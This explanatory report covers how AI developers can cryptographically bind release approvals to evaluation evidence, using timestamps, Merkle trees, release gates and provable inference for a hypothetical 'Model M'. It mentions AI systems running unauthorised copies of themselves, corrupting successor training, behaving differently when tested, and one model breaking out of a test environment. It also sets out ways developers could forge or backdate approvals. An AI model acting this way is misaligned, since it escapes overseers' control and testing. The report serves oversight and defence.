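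Once signed, the approval needs to be stored somewhere the developer can't quietly edit it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT, a standard for this from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The standard mentions release approvals as one kind of statement it could cover. A signer sends a statement to a transparency service, which checks it, adds it to an append-only record and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains a proof that the statement is in the record, much like the 14 hashes that prove a file is in Model M's bundle.

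The service's operator can set conditions for accepting a statement, such as requiring every release approval to contain an evidence hash. But an approval may be too sensitive to send outside the company. In that case, the standard published by the RFC Editor lets the signer submit only a hash of the approval, so the service can't see whether it cites any evidence. Model M's signer could solve this by repeating the root hash in the statement's header, which the service can read.

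Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest signer can still register a false statement. The record makes the statement harder to deny or hide later. Different people can also register conflicting statements about the same product, so Model M's cybersecurity lead could register the dissent without relying on the executive to include it.

### Transcripts or a summary

If a developer hashed only the 1,100-page report, which would be easier to store and would match what the signer was supposed to read, the transcripts could change without affecting the approval. If the report gave a refusal rate of 98%, an examiner could not tell whether the transcripts on file were the ones behind that figure.

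If only the transcripts are hashed, the developer could show the signer a favourable report and later give the examiner a more candid one, and both would be consistent with the same root hash. The sample approval therefore includes the root hash for the evidence and a separate hash for the report.

Storage and secrecy are fairly weak reasons to leave out transcripts, because the hashes take up almost no space and publishing the root hash does not publish the transcripts. The developer must still keep the files, because nobody can check a score using only a transcript's hash. If the developer must delete a file, for example because the file contains a tester's personal details, its hash can stay in the tree so that the other 16,383 files remain checkable. The manifest should then record who deleted the file and why, in a signed note outside the original bundle.

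### One approval or several

Salfeld-Nebgen would split the evidence by source. In an example about deploying software, an AI agent needs separate signed statements from the systems that handle testing, code review and security scans, so no single party can supply the whole case for deployment. A fixed rule then requires, among other things, that the tests passed, at least two people approved the code, and the scan found no serious vulnerabilities. If any statement is missing, the deployment stops.

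For Model M, this would mean separate approvals for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A biologist could judge the biology results better than an executive, and would have far less to read. A correction to the cybersecurity tests would leave the biology approval intact. But risks can combine. If Model M were only moderately good at hacking and at working unsupervised for days, each specialist might reasonably approve it, even though the two abilities together made it dangerous. Separate approvals also make it easier for everyone to assume that someone else was responsible for the decision.

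A Merkle tree allows both arrangements. Suppose the 12 evaluations fall into four areas of three, and each area has 4,096 files. After 12 rounds of pairing, each area has its own root hash, and two more rounds combine the four into the root hash for the bundle. Specialists sign the root hashes for their areas. The executive signs the bundle's root hash and remains responsible for the whole release. A proof that a biology transcript belongs to the biology evidence takes 12 hashes, and two more connect it to the executive's approval.

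This seems better than a single signature or a set of unconnected ones. Its main drawback is the time it takes, because the executive can't finish until all four specialists have signed. Model M's eleven minutes would probably not be enough.

### When the evidence changes

Suppose the evaluator finds a bug at 15:20 in the program that graded one of the cybersecurity tests. The evaluator regrades 40 transcripts and closes a corrected bundle at 16:30. The new bundle has a different root hash, so the approval from 14:11 doesn't cover it. The cybersecurity specialist and the executive have to sign again before the 18:00 launch, but the other three specialists' approvals remain valid.

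Code-hosting sites have a similar rule. On GitHub, programmers propose changes in a pull request, and colleagues approve them before anyone merges them into the main program. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site records which changes a reviewer approved. If project administrators turn on the setting, GitHub can dismiss the approval when the changes later differ and block the merge until someone approves again. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the open-source security group OpenSSF, recommends this setting because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge.

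GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes how GitHub closed two loopholes that year. An approval now counts only towards the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. If administrators have switched on dismissal, the approval also lapses when the shared code underneath the request changes. The second rule matters for AI models because a new system prompt could change Model M's behaviour while all 16,384 evidence files stayed the same. The approval should lapse in that case too, and it would, because it contains the hash of the configuration.

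If an approval lapses every time someone corrects a typo, the executive may start signing without looking. For complex pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub offers a compromise in which earlier approvals stay valid as long as someone other than the author approves the latest change. It also warns that dismissing old approvals is safer for projects worried about people slipping in unapproved content. For a release with potentially catastrophic risks, the stricter rule is probably worth the trouble. The evaluator can reduce the burden by putting trivial corrections in a separate errata note and reopening the bundle only for changes that could affect the decision.

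The tree also helps the signer see what changed. Software compares the old and new root hashes, then the two hashes below each, and follows whichever ones differ. If someone edited a single file, the software finds it in 14 steps. Comparing the two manifests is simpler when files have been added or removed. The executive can then read the 40 regraded results first, though the new signature should cover the entire bundle.

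Some important changes don't alter any hash. If an outside researcher finds a way around Model M's bioweapons filter a week after launch, the approval will still match the old evidence and the live configuration, so somebody has to report the finding and declare the approval out of date. Under SCITT, according to the RFC Editor's text, an issuer who learns of a change in a product's quality should register a new statement about it. The developer's rules should name the person responsible for this, because otherwise the new statement may never be registered.

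Expiry dates are a backstop for changes that nobody reports. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that facts can change between a check and the action that relies on it, and that a deadline limits this period but doesn't eliminate the risk. Model M's approval therefore has two deadlines. The first requires a launch within 24 hours, while the evidence is fresh, and the second requires a new approval within 90 days. Neither should depend on when the signer's cryptographic key expires, since a key can expire while the approval is still current.

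GitHub's rule offers little guidance once a model is in use, because dismissing an approval doesn't remove code that has already been merged. Shutting down Model M as soon as its approval lapsed could disrupt millions of users, but leaving it running indefinitely would make the lapse meaningless. The approval could set a deadline of, say, 72 hours to obtain a new approval or return to the last approved configuration, with immediate restrictions if the new evidence reaches a blocking level. OpenAI's four-day reversal of the GPT-4o update suggests that such a deadline is plausible.

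A renewal after 90 days should be based on a new bundle that includes incidents and test results since the launch. If the signer could sign the old root hash again, the renewal would extend the deadline without anyone having checked how the model behaved in use. A developer that publishes regular risk reports, as Anthropic does, would have new material for the bundle.

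## What the hash proves about the order of events

An outsider who trusts neither Model M's executive nor the clock on the executive's computer can still work out that the evidence came before the signature. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The executive's signature covers the root hash, c49d…17fa, so whoever signed already had that hash.
2. The practical way to get the hash is to calculate it from the finished files, or to receive it from someone who has done so.
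3. Nobody could have chosen the hash first and made files to fit it later.
4. Nobody could have guessed the exact contents of the files before the tests produced them.

The files were therefore complete before the executive signed. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state the principle that a hash "must follow its associated document in time".

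The argument assumes that nobody can forge the signature, only the executive can use the signing key, the hash function has no exploitable weakness, and the evidence contains something unpredictable. If any of these assumptions is false, the inferred order of events may be wrong.

Even when they all hold, the executive could have signed invented results, or signed without reading them.

The hash also shows the order of events but not when they happened. Model M's approval would pass the same check if the evaluator had closed the evidence in June and the executive had signed in December.

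### Putting a time on the signature

Bayer and colleagues explain how to show when a record was made. To show that it was made after a certain moment, its maker must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. To show that it existed before a certain moment, someone must use it to cause an event that others can observe.

For Model M, the unpredictable item could be a long random number from a public service that publishes a new one every minute. If the approval contains the number from 14:05, the executive signed after 14:05. The executive could have signed much later, because anyone can copy an old number into a new approval.

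An outside examiner could also supply the number. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this with signed records of an AI agent's actions. The checker sent a fresh random number, and the signed response had to include it. When Sokolov reused an old response to answer a new number, the check failed.

The observable event could be the outside timestamp the developer gets for the approval at 14:12. The hash the developer sends to the timestamping service must cover the executive's signature as well as the text. Otherwise the developer could get a timestamp for an unsigned draft and have the executive sign it the next day.

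The evaluator can do the same when closing the evidence, which gives four limits:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Public random number from 13:58 in the evaluator's closing statement | The evaluator closed the evidence after 13:58 |
| Outside timestamp on the root hash at 14:01 | The evaluator closed it before 14:01 |
| Public random number from 14:05 in the approval | The executive signed after 14:05 |
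| Outside timestamp on the signed approval at 14:12 | The executive signed before 14:12 |

The executive therefore signed between 4 and 14 minutes after the evidence closed. The upper figure is more useful because it means nobody could have spent more than 14 minutes on the finished bundle before signing, although the executive may have read drafts earlier.

Without the random numbers, the timestamps would give only the latest possible times. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, warn that a timestamp generally shows only that nobody has backdated a document, because its author may have written it long before. They add that if timestamping is part of creating the document, the timestamp limits how early as well as how late the document could have been created. Model M's signing software could do this by fetching the random number, taking the signature and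 sending the result to the service in one operation.

### Whether the timestamping service could lie

A timestamping service could help a developer backdate an approval by signing a false time. Haber and Stornetta address this by linking the timestamps. Each one contains a sequence number, the time, the customer's identity, the hash that the customer sent, and data from the previous timestamp. The service also tells each customer who came next.

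Suppose that, the day after the launch, the service tried to backdate Model M's approval to 14:12 the previous day. The next customer's timestamp would have to contain the approval's hash, but the service has already issued that timestamp without it. An examiner can ask that customer for the timestamp, then ask the customer after that, and so on for as long as seems worthwhile. The service can't issue timestamps for future times either, because it doesn't yet have the requests that would come just before them.

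The links show only that a document came after the previous request and before the next one. A service that receives one request a day could not show that the executive signed before an 18:00 launch, but a service that receives one every second could.

Haber and Stornetta also suggest a scheme without a central service. The document's hash determines which members of a large group must sign and date it, so the author can't choose friendly witnesses. If a fraction *p* of the members would lie and the rules require *k* witnesses, a forger must try about (1/*p*)^*k* versions of the document to get a group in which every witness would lie. With one liar in ten and 20 witnesses, that is about 10^20 versions.

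A log of release approvals could use a few named witnesses instead. Suppose five outside organisations each keep the latest hash of the log. When the developer adds an entry, each organisation checks that the new log contains everything in the old one, then signs the new hash. If examiners require three of the five signatures, any two groups of signers share at least one witness, so the developer could show different logs to different people only if at least one witness cheated.

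Printing a hash in a newspaper is a simpler way to prove that it existed by that date, because thousands of copies end up in homes and libraries. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with one of the hashes in *The New York Times*. A newspaper is too slow to prove that an approval came before a launch the same evening, but printing the timestamping service's latest hash would make it much harder for the service to rewrite its records later.

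### Evidence that someone could guess

Suppose Model M's evidence were only a sheet of 12 pass-or-fail results. There are 2^12 = 4,096 possible sheets. Before testing began, the executive could have a program write and hash every sheet and sign an approval for each, which would take seconds. When the real results arrived, the executive would keep the approval that matched and delete the other 4,095. The remaining approval would contain the correct hash, although the executive had signed it before the tests.

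The executive could probably manage with far fewer. If any failure blocks the release, the only approval worth signing in advance is the one for 12 passes. If the rules allow up to two failures, 79 possible sheets would permit release.

More detailed scores help less if an executive can roughly predict them. Twelve whole-number scores from 0 to 100 have about 2^80 possible combinations. But an executive who has seen early results might be able to guess each score to within five points, which leaves 11^12, or about 3.1 trillion, combinations. A data centre could produce that many signatures.

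Full transcripts are much harder to guess, because a model usually words its answers differently each time. But the evaluator doesn't create all the files at the last moment. By 13:50, 16,383 of them may be on a shared drive, and the only file missing may be a standard statement that the evaluations are complete. An executive who knew the wording could write that statement, calculate the root hash and sign while the evaluator was still checking for errors.

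The completion value prevents this, provided that the evaluator creates it only after the final check. It has 256 bits, so there are about 10^77 possible values, too many to sign an approval for each one. The value must come from a proper random number generator. If the evaluator used the time of day in seconds, there would be only 86,400 possibilities.

The value also has to stay secret until the work is finished, so the scheme depends on the evaluator not revealing it early. If the evaluator works for the executive, the executive could ask for it at 09:00. An outside examiner could make this harder by contributing a second random number and releasing it only when the evaluator declares the tests finished. The executive would then need help from both of them.

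The public random number offers some protection even if everyone colludes. Nobody at 09:00 knows which number the public service will publish at 13:58, so a bundle prepared at 09:00 could contain only a number published by then. That would look odd in evidence that the evaluator supposedly closed at 14:00. The secret value is still useful because, without it, anyone with the other files could calculate the root hash once the public number is out.

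### Weak hash functions

If the hash function is weak, someone can publish a hash first and choose the document afterwards. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had predicted the result with a PlayStation 3. They published a hash of their prediction and promised to release the document after the election.

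The three researchers had really made 12 documents, each naming a different winner, and all 12 had the same hash. They used MD5, an older hash function that other researchers had broken in 2004. Each document contained a hidden image, and they adjusted the data in these images until the hashes matched. This took 11 collisions, meaning pairs of different inputs with the same hash. They could make each collision in less than two days with one PlayStation and an ordinary computer.

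A dishonest evaluator could have used the same trick to prepare 12 versions of Model M's results, from excellent to alarming. The executive's signature would be valid for all of them, since a signature is calculated from the hash. Stevens and colleagues showed this by signing their own documents. Checking the file might not expose the trick either, because each of their documents contained only one candidate's name.

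Their method came from *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006), which showed how to do this even when the attacker has no list of possible results. The attacker begins with a huge number of starting points and searches for data that makes pairs of them collide, which halves the number of points. The attacker repeats this until a single hash remains, then publishes it. Once the real results are known, the attacker searches for filler that connects them to any one of the starting points, then follows the prepared path to the published hash.

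For a hash of *n* bits and 2^*k* starting points, the number of hash calculations is about:

```
2^(n − k)  +  2^(n/2 + k/2 + 2)
```

The first term is the search after the results are known, and the second is the preparation. More starting points make the search shorter but the preparation longer. The total is lowest when *k* is about (*n* − 5)/3.

For SHA-256, which Model M's developer uses, *n* is 256 and the best *k* is about 84. Kelsey and Kohno put the total at about 2^172 calculations. That is far fewer than the 2^256 that trial and error would take, but a network making 10^21 calculations a second would still need more than 10^23 years.

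The attack takes less computation if the possible results are known in advance. Preparing for all 4,096 pass/fail sheets would take about 2^136 calculations by Kelsey and Kohno's formulas. An attacker who handles the 12 results one at a time, making colliding "pass" and "fail" versions of each, would need about 12 × 2^128. The same network would still need about 130 billion years to do this.

All these figures assume that the attacker must find collisions by brute force. The general attack on MD5 would take about 2^87 calculations, but Stevens and colleagues used a shortcut and needed only days. If someone found a comparable shortcut for SHA-256, evidence-bound approvals would no longer prove the order of events. Kelsey and Kohno's main lesson is that a hash function with a collision weakness is hard to use safely, even for purposes that don't seem to depend on collisions.

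A completion value would not prevent the attack, which works whatever the results contain. However, the attacker needs to add filler to the evidence, so the executive would need the evaluator's help. In the general attack on SHA-256, the filler would be about 92 blocks of 64 bytes, or 5,888 bytes. That wouldn't fit in the 32 bytes of a completion value, but it would fit easily in a transcript. Kelsey and Kohno suggest using ordinary text with many small variations in wording, so the filler needn't look like gibberish.

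### A history rebuilt in private

A developer that still holds all the records can backdate an approval without breaking the cryptography. Suppose Model M had launched in June with no approval, and a regulator asked to see one in December. The developer could assemble a bundle, create a completion value, have the executive sign, and build a new log with June dates throughout. Every hash would match. The evidence would have come before the signature, as the approval implies, but both would date from December.

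Haber and Stornetta recognised this problem in their own scheme. The only way they saw to cheat was to prepare a false chain of timestamps long enough to exhaust the most suspicious examiner. This is easy when one company owns the whole chain, because the examiner has no other customers to ask.

The remedy is to place a hash outside the company. The developer can then rewrite only what it has added to the log since. If it sends out the log's latest hash only at midnight, Model M's whole release falls between two hashes, and the developer could invent the approval at 23:00. It should therefore send the hash after the approval is signed and before the model launches. It could also print the hash of the signed approval in the 18:00 release announcement, where thousands of people would see it. This would take almost no effort and would show that the approval existed by then.

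A developer could also send out several hashes and later reveal only the convenient one. For example, the executive might sign both an approval and a refusal at 14:11, get timestamps for both, and destroy whichever proved embarrassing. Both timestamps would be genuine. To prevent this, the developer should send all its release decisions to one log with numbered entries, and examiners should ask to see the document behind every number. A missing document should count against the developer.

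### A key in someone else's hands

The ordering argument applies to whoever used the key, who may not be the executive. Many executives let assistants handle their email and routine paperwork, and may give them a signing key too. A developer could also write a script that waits for the root hash and signs within a second. The signature would come after the evidence, as the rules require, but no one would have made a decision at that point.

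Exact times can reveal that a crude script signed an approval. If the evidence closed at 14:00:00 and the signature arrived at 14:00:01, no person assessed the evidence in between. But a longer gap doesn't show that someone did, because a script can be set to wait eleven minutes before signing.

Sokolov similarly argues that a signature on an AI agent's record shows that the agent's software held the key, but not which software it was. Sokolov proposes using a security chip to measure what a machine has loaded and sign the measurements together with a hash of the record. In Sokolov's experiment, the check passed when nothing had changed, raised an alarm when Sokolov altered the measurement that stood for the AI model, and failed when Sokolov substituted a false record.

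This was a small test with a simulated chip on one computer, so it shows that the method can work but not how secure it would be on real hardware. For Model M, a chip in the executive's signing device could show that the approved signing program was running. That would reveal whether a script had replaced the program, but not whether an assistant who knew the PIN had borrowed the device.

The developer can make delegation less convenient by keeping the key in a device that can't export it and requires a fingerprint for every signature. An executive could still give a fingerprint whenever an assistant asked. If the executive is away, it would be better for a deputy to sign with a separate key under the deputy's own name, so the record shows who signed.

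### A decision made before the signature

No cryptographic method can show when someone made a decision. Model M's executive could decide to release the model before anyone has tested it, as leaders did in the GPT-4o launch, and still wait until 14:11 to sign.

A developer can at least prove that it set its standards before it saw the results. Model M's test plan lists the results that would block a release. If the executive signs the plan and the developer gets an outside timestamp for it before testing starts, nobody can quietly loosen the standards after a bad score. An approval that contradicts the plan would need an explanation, though the signed plan and timestamp don't show that the executive had an open mind.

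The time limits can also support other evidence. An email sent three days before the signature that says "we're launching whatever happens" is more damaging if the executive signed within 14 minutes of the final results. A quick signature is ambiguous on its own, because the executive might have followed every test closely for a month and had only one result left to check.

### What AI has changed in cryptography

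A developer might need to prove the order of events years later, perhaps in a court case about harm from Model M. The approval would then depend on signatures and hashes that attackers could have studied for years. In 2026, AI models became much better at finding weaknesses in both.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack reduced the expected work to recover a secret key of the smallest size from 2^64 steps to 2^38. HAWK was not in use, and the attack does not apply to other signature methods. The same Claude model also improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic reported no attack on SHA-256. Even a tenfold improvement would reduce 2^172 calculations only to about 2^169.

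More serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

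The companies have not named the algorithms. The weaknesses are probably in older public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, because the post-quantum standards replace them. Most digital signatures today use one of these methods. SHA-256 is probably unaffected. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions and can use SHA-256, so a serious flaw in SHA-256 would be hard to reconcile with the companies' statement.

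This suggests keeping SHA-256 for the evidence and changing the signature. Model M's executive could sign with a post-quantum method now and add an older kind of signature for software that can't yet read the new one, as long as up-to-date software requires the post-quantum signature. NIST's standards include SLH-DSA and ML-DSA, which uses mathematical structures called lattices. SLH-DSA signatures are longer, but a few thousand extra bytes hardly matter for a document signed once per release. SLH-DSA also avoids relying on lattices, which Anthropic's researchers have been studying too. The companies say that work is unrelated to the new weaknesses.

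Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. The US National Security Agency wants the operators of national security systems to hurry as well, and to make their algorithms easy to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A developer should therefore check that a signing device can accept new algorithms before buying it.

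### Keeping old approvals valid

If someone breaks the executive's signature method in 2030, a forger could produce a new approval and date it 2026. The developer could also disown a genuine approval by calling it a forgery. Bayer and colleagues propose timestamping the document and its signature together before the method fails. The pair remains good evidence because the timestamp shows it existed when only the holder of the key could have produced it.

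This works only if the timestamp can still be trusted after the signature no longer can. If the timestamping service signs with the same weak method and nothing else supports its timestamps, a forger could fake those too. Haber and Stornetta note that the links between timestamps fix the order of events without relying on signatures. A chain of SHA-256 hashes with copies in newspapers or with outside witnesses would therefore still be useful even if every signature on it became worthless.

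A break in the hash function would do more damage. Haber and Stornetta compare timestamps with electronic payments that rely on a similar function. Payments made before the break stay valid, but every earlier timestamp becomes doubtful because someone could make a different document to fit an old hash. The developer would have to get new timestamps with a stronger hash function while the old one was still sound.

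A new timestamp must cover both the document and the old timestamp. If it covers only the old timestamp, and that one identifies the document by a broken hash, someone could still swap the document. Haber and Stornetta recommended timestamping only the old timestamp in 1991, but the following year, with Bayer, they called this a mistake.

For Model M, this means hashing all 16,384 files again with the new function, building a new root hash, and timestamping it together with the old approval and its timestamp. A developer that has kept only the root hash can't do this. If it has deleted some files for privacy reasons, it can renew the proof for the remaining files, but the proof for the deleted ones will always depend on the old hash function.

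## Blocking releases that lack a valid approval

An approval has no effect on Model M's launch unless something checks for it. Otherwise, staff could start the model on the company's servers at 18:00 and deal with the approval the next morning. A release gate is a program that checks for a valid approval before any server loads the model's weights, and blocks the loading if it doesn't find one.

### What the gate checks

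Just before the launch, Model M's gate would check that:

1. the signatures are genuine and belong to the executive and the four specialists;
2. the root hash in the approval matches the one the evaluator signed, and the stored evidence files still produce it;
3. the outside log contains the approval;
4. the approval has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it;
5. the approval covers request 0412 and a launch to the public;
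6. the weights, system prompt, safeguard settings and tools on the server match the hashes in the configuration file.

The last check is the hardest, because a large model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, and someone could change them after the gate has checked them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, addresses this by building a Merkle tree over the weights. Whenever the server reads a block of data from disk, dm-verity, a Linux component, checks it against the tree's root hash. If someone swapped a block of Model M's weights after the launch, the read would fail. A person with full control of the machine could still alter the copy in its memory.

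The gate must also control something the release requires, or staff could bypass it. The developer could encrypt the stored weights and have the gate release the decryption key only to servers that pass its checks. This works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy from training.

### Google's gate for its own software

Google already runs a gate like this for ordinary software. The company says Borg, its internal system for running programs, launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week. A few model releases a month would be a light load by comparison.

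Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how Google checks programs before running them. The owners of each service write a policy for what may run under its name. By default, Google must be able to trace the program to source code in its official repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it. Settings go through the same review. When someone asks Borg to start a program, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the program passes, the controller gives it the credentials it needs to identify itself to other services. The check applies even to people with the authority to deploy. Changing a policy also requires a review, so an engineer can't loosen the rules alone.

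The gate rechecks running programs at least once a day. If one no longer meets its policy, the gate alerts the owners but leaves the program running.

Two features of Google's gate would need to change for AI models. The gate confirms that someone reviewed the code, so an AI developer would have to write a policy that also requires an approval with a root hash. Google also exempts some work that it considers unsuited to human review before deployment, including the iterative development of machine learning code, and uses other controls there. An AI developer that copied this exemption could exempt most of its work.

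A developer could introduce the gate gradually. Google's *Binary Authorization* describes a version sold to customers, which has a trial mode that lets deployments through but records which ones it would have blocked. Using such a mode for a month would show the developer how many of its launches lacked a valid approval.

### When staff use the model first

Model M's approval covers a public launch. If the developer's own researchers had been using the model for months to write code and run experiments, the gate would have come too late for some of the most serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes, for example, that a model with harmful aims could start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or try to corrupt the training of its successor. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*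 (2025) adds that even storing a powerful model's weights is risky, because someone could steal them.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues against holding a model back from the public unless the company also delays development and internal use. These delays can be long. When it came out, Anthropic had been holding back its Claude Mythos model from the public for four months. A gate that applied only to public launches could worsen the gap between internal and public use, since the developer could keep using a model that had failed its tests while everyone else waited.

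So the gate should cover internal use, but the developer has to decide when that use begins. According to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a METR chart dates each of Anthropic's internal models from when most employees could use it. That is reasonable for a chart, but a gate with the same rule would let a hundred researchers use Model M indefinitely, as long as most of their colleagues couldn't.

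Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter definition of deployment that covers any use beyond safety testing. Before using a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) for anything else, the developer would have to file the checkpoint's hash with an auditor and wait a set number of days. Wang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those involving groups of AI agents, long tasks or memory.

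The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, but Wang hasn't decided what. This gap is a weak point because the developer is the first to judge whether the rule applies.

The developer could keep training a checkpoint during the wait. Wang considered blocking this too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Delayed training could also let improvements in methods build up and then take effect all at once.

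The developer could file the hash and then let ten days pass without testing the weights. Requiring an evidence-bound approval would keep staff from using untested weights. If Model M's developer filed the hash of its weights on 1 June, staff could start using the model on 11 June at the earliest, and only with a signed approval containing the hash of finished test results for those weights.

Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research inside the company, and its chief executive has proposed a longer wait. His principles for AI legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), include a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would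 delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They see this as a reason to doubt that the waits would slow AI enough. The finding also suggests that a developer could take two weeks to test a model and read the results without slowing its research much.

A model might be too dangerous to release and still be useful inside a company for finding security flaws. Separate approvals for the first internal use and the public launch, each with its own evidence, therefore seem better than one approval for both. Brinton's simpler proposal would limit companies to publicly released models for their own AI research, so that one approval would cover both uses.

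The evaluator still has to run Model M before anyone can approve it. Google lets test programs run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data, and an AI developer could similarly issue a permit for testing. The permit should name the machines and people it covers and have an end date. The machines also need strong isolation, given that one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

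### Tested versions and released versions

Developers often keep improving a model while others test it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what companies have disclosed about this. Outside testers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro spent some weeks testing a February 2024 checkpoint, so their results wouldn't cover any changes Google made afterwards. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, which was apparently the longest documented period of access among recent models. It shared preliminary results on 1 August. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations.

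If Model M's developer finished training two weeks before the planned launch, it would have to postpone the launch, shorten the tests or let the evaluator start on an earlier version.

A hash can't show whether two versions are similar enough. Developers often store a model's weights as less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run. This changes the hashes of the weight files, though the model's answers may be almost the same. Wang mentions starting the wait from a checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one, but someone would have to decide how similar is sufficient.

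The gate should probably accept only the exact configuration in the approval. The approval could still rely on some tests of an earlier version if it named both versions, listed the changes and included new tests of the final one. Suppose nine of Model M's 12 evaluations are automated and take a night to run. The evaluator could repeat those on the final version. The other three need weeks of work by human experts, who could repeat a sample of 50 tasks and keep the earlier results if the scores differed by less than a limit set in the test plan. The executive would then have to openly accept the remaining difference.

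Apollo Research argues that testing the final version isn't enough either. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo proposes embedding outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. It has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing still holds. Model M's evidence bundle should therefore include tests of earlier versions and incidents from internal use, as well as tests of the release version.

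### Checking which model is answering

The gate runs inside the company, so a customer who queries Model M can't see whether the gate worked. The developer could approve one model and serve another, perhaps because the second is cheaper to run.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, has a plan for making this checkable. Audrey Tang, who was involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, compares AI models with operating systems, whose components often have published hashes, and proposes something similar for AI models in three steps:

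- The developer includes an identity hash in the name of each model version it deploys. It also runs the model in a way that always gives the same answer to the same input, so that people can replay a conversation later.
- A trusted execution environment records the tests behind the model's published safety assessment, including complete transcripts.
- The developer places an exact copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will release the copy, for example once public models are at least as capable in every risky area.

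At first, the published hash doesn't prove which model produced the answers, because a developer could attach Model M's hash to answers from any model. Once the escrowed copy came out, possibly years after the launch, anyone with enough computing power could replay old questions and compare the answers. An outside examiner with access to the weights could run the same test much earlier.

Until then, Tang suggests using cryptographic proofs that a particular answer came from a particular model. These proofs don't reveal the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then attaches a proof to each answer, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment.

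A commitment to Model M's weights could link its tests to its public service. If proofs for an evaluation transcript and for a customer's answer both match it, the same weights produced both. The approval should include a hash of the commitment so that the developer can't substitute another later.

The proofs are expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters:

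| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model; covers about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100, a high-end AI chip |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Computing overhead | About 72 times normal serving per chip, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

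At these rates, proofs for a million requests would take up almost 19 terabytes. The developer could instead prove one answer in a thousand, which would add about 7% to its computing costs. If it secretly used another model for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. The examiner must choose which answers to check after the developer has sent them, or the developer could use the approved model only for those. The ordinary serving software would also have to give exactly the same answers as the proving software.

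FlashProve is still a prototype. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, formal security proof and running code describe the same system, so people need to compare them by hand. A valid proof also wouldn't show that a separate program, such as Model M's bioweapons filter, was switched on.

Some researchers have developed checks that require less computation. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Someone else running the same model can use these fingerprints to detect a change in the model or the prompt. This takes a fraction of the original computation, but the checker would need access to the weights, even for a secret model like Model M. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose replacing full proofs with a check based on sampling, because earlier proof systems took hundreds of seconds per question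 for models with billions of parameters.

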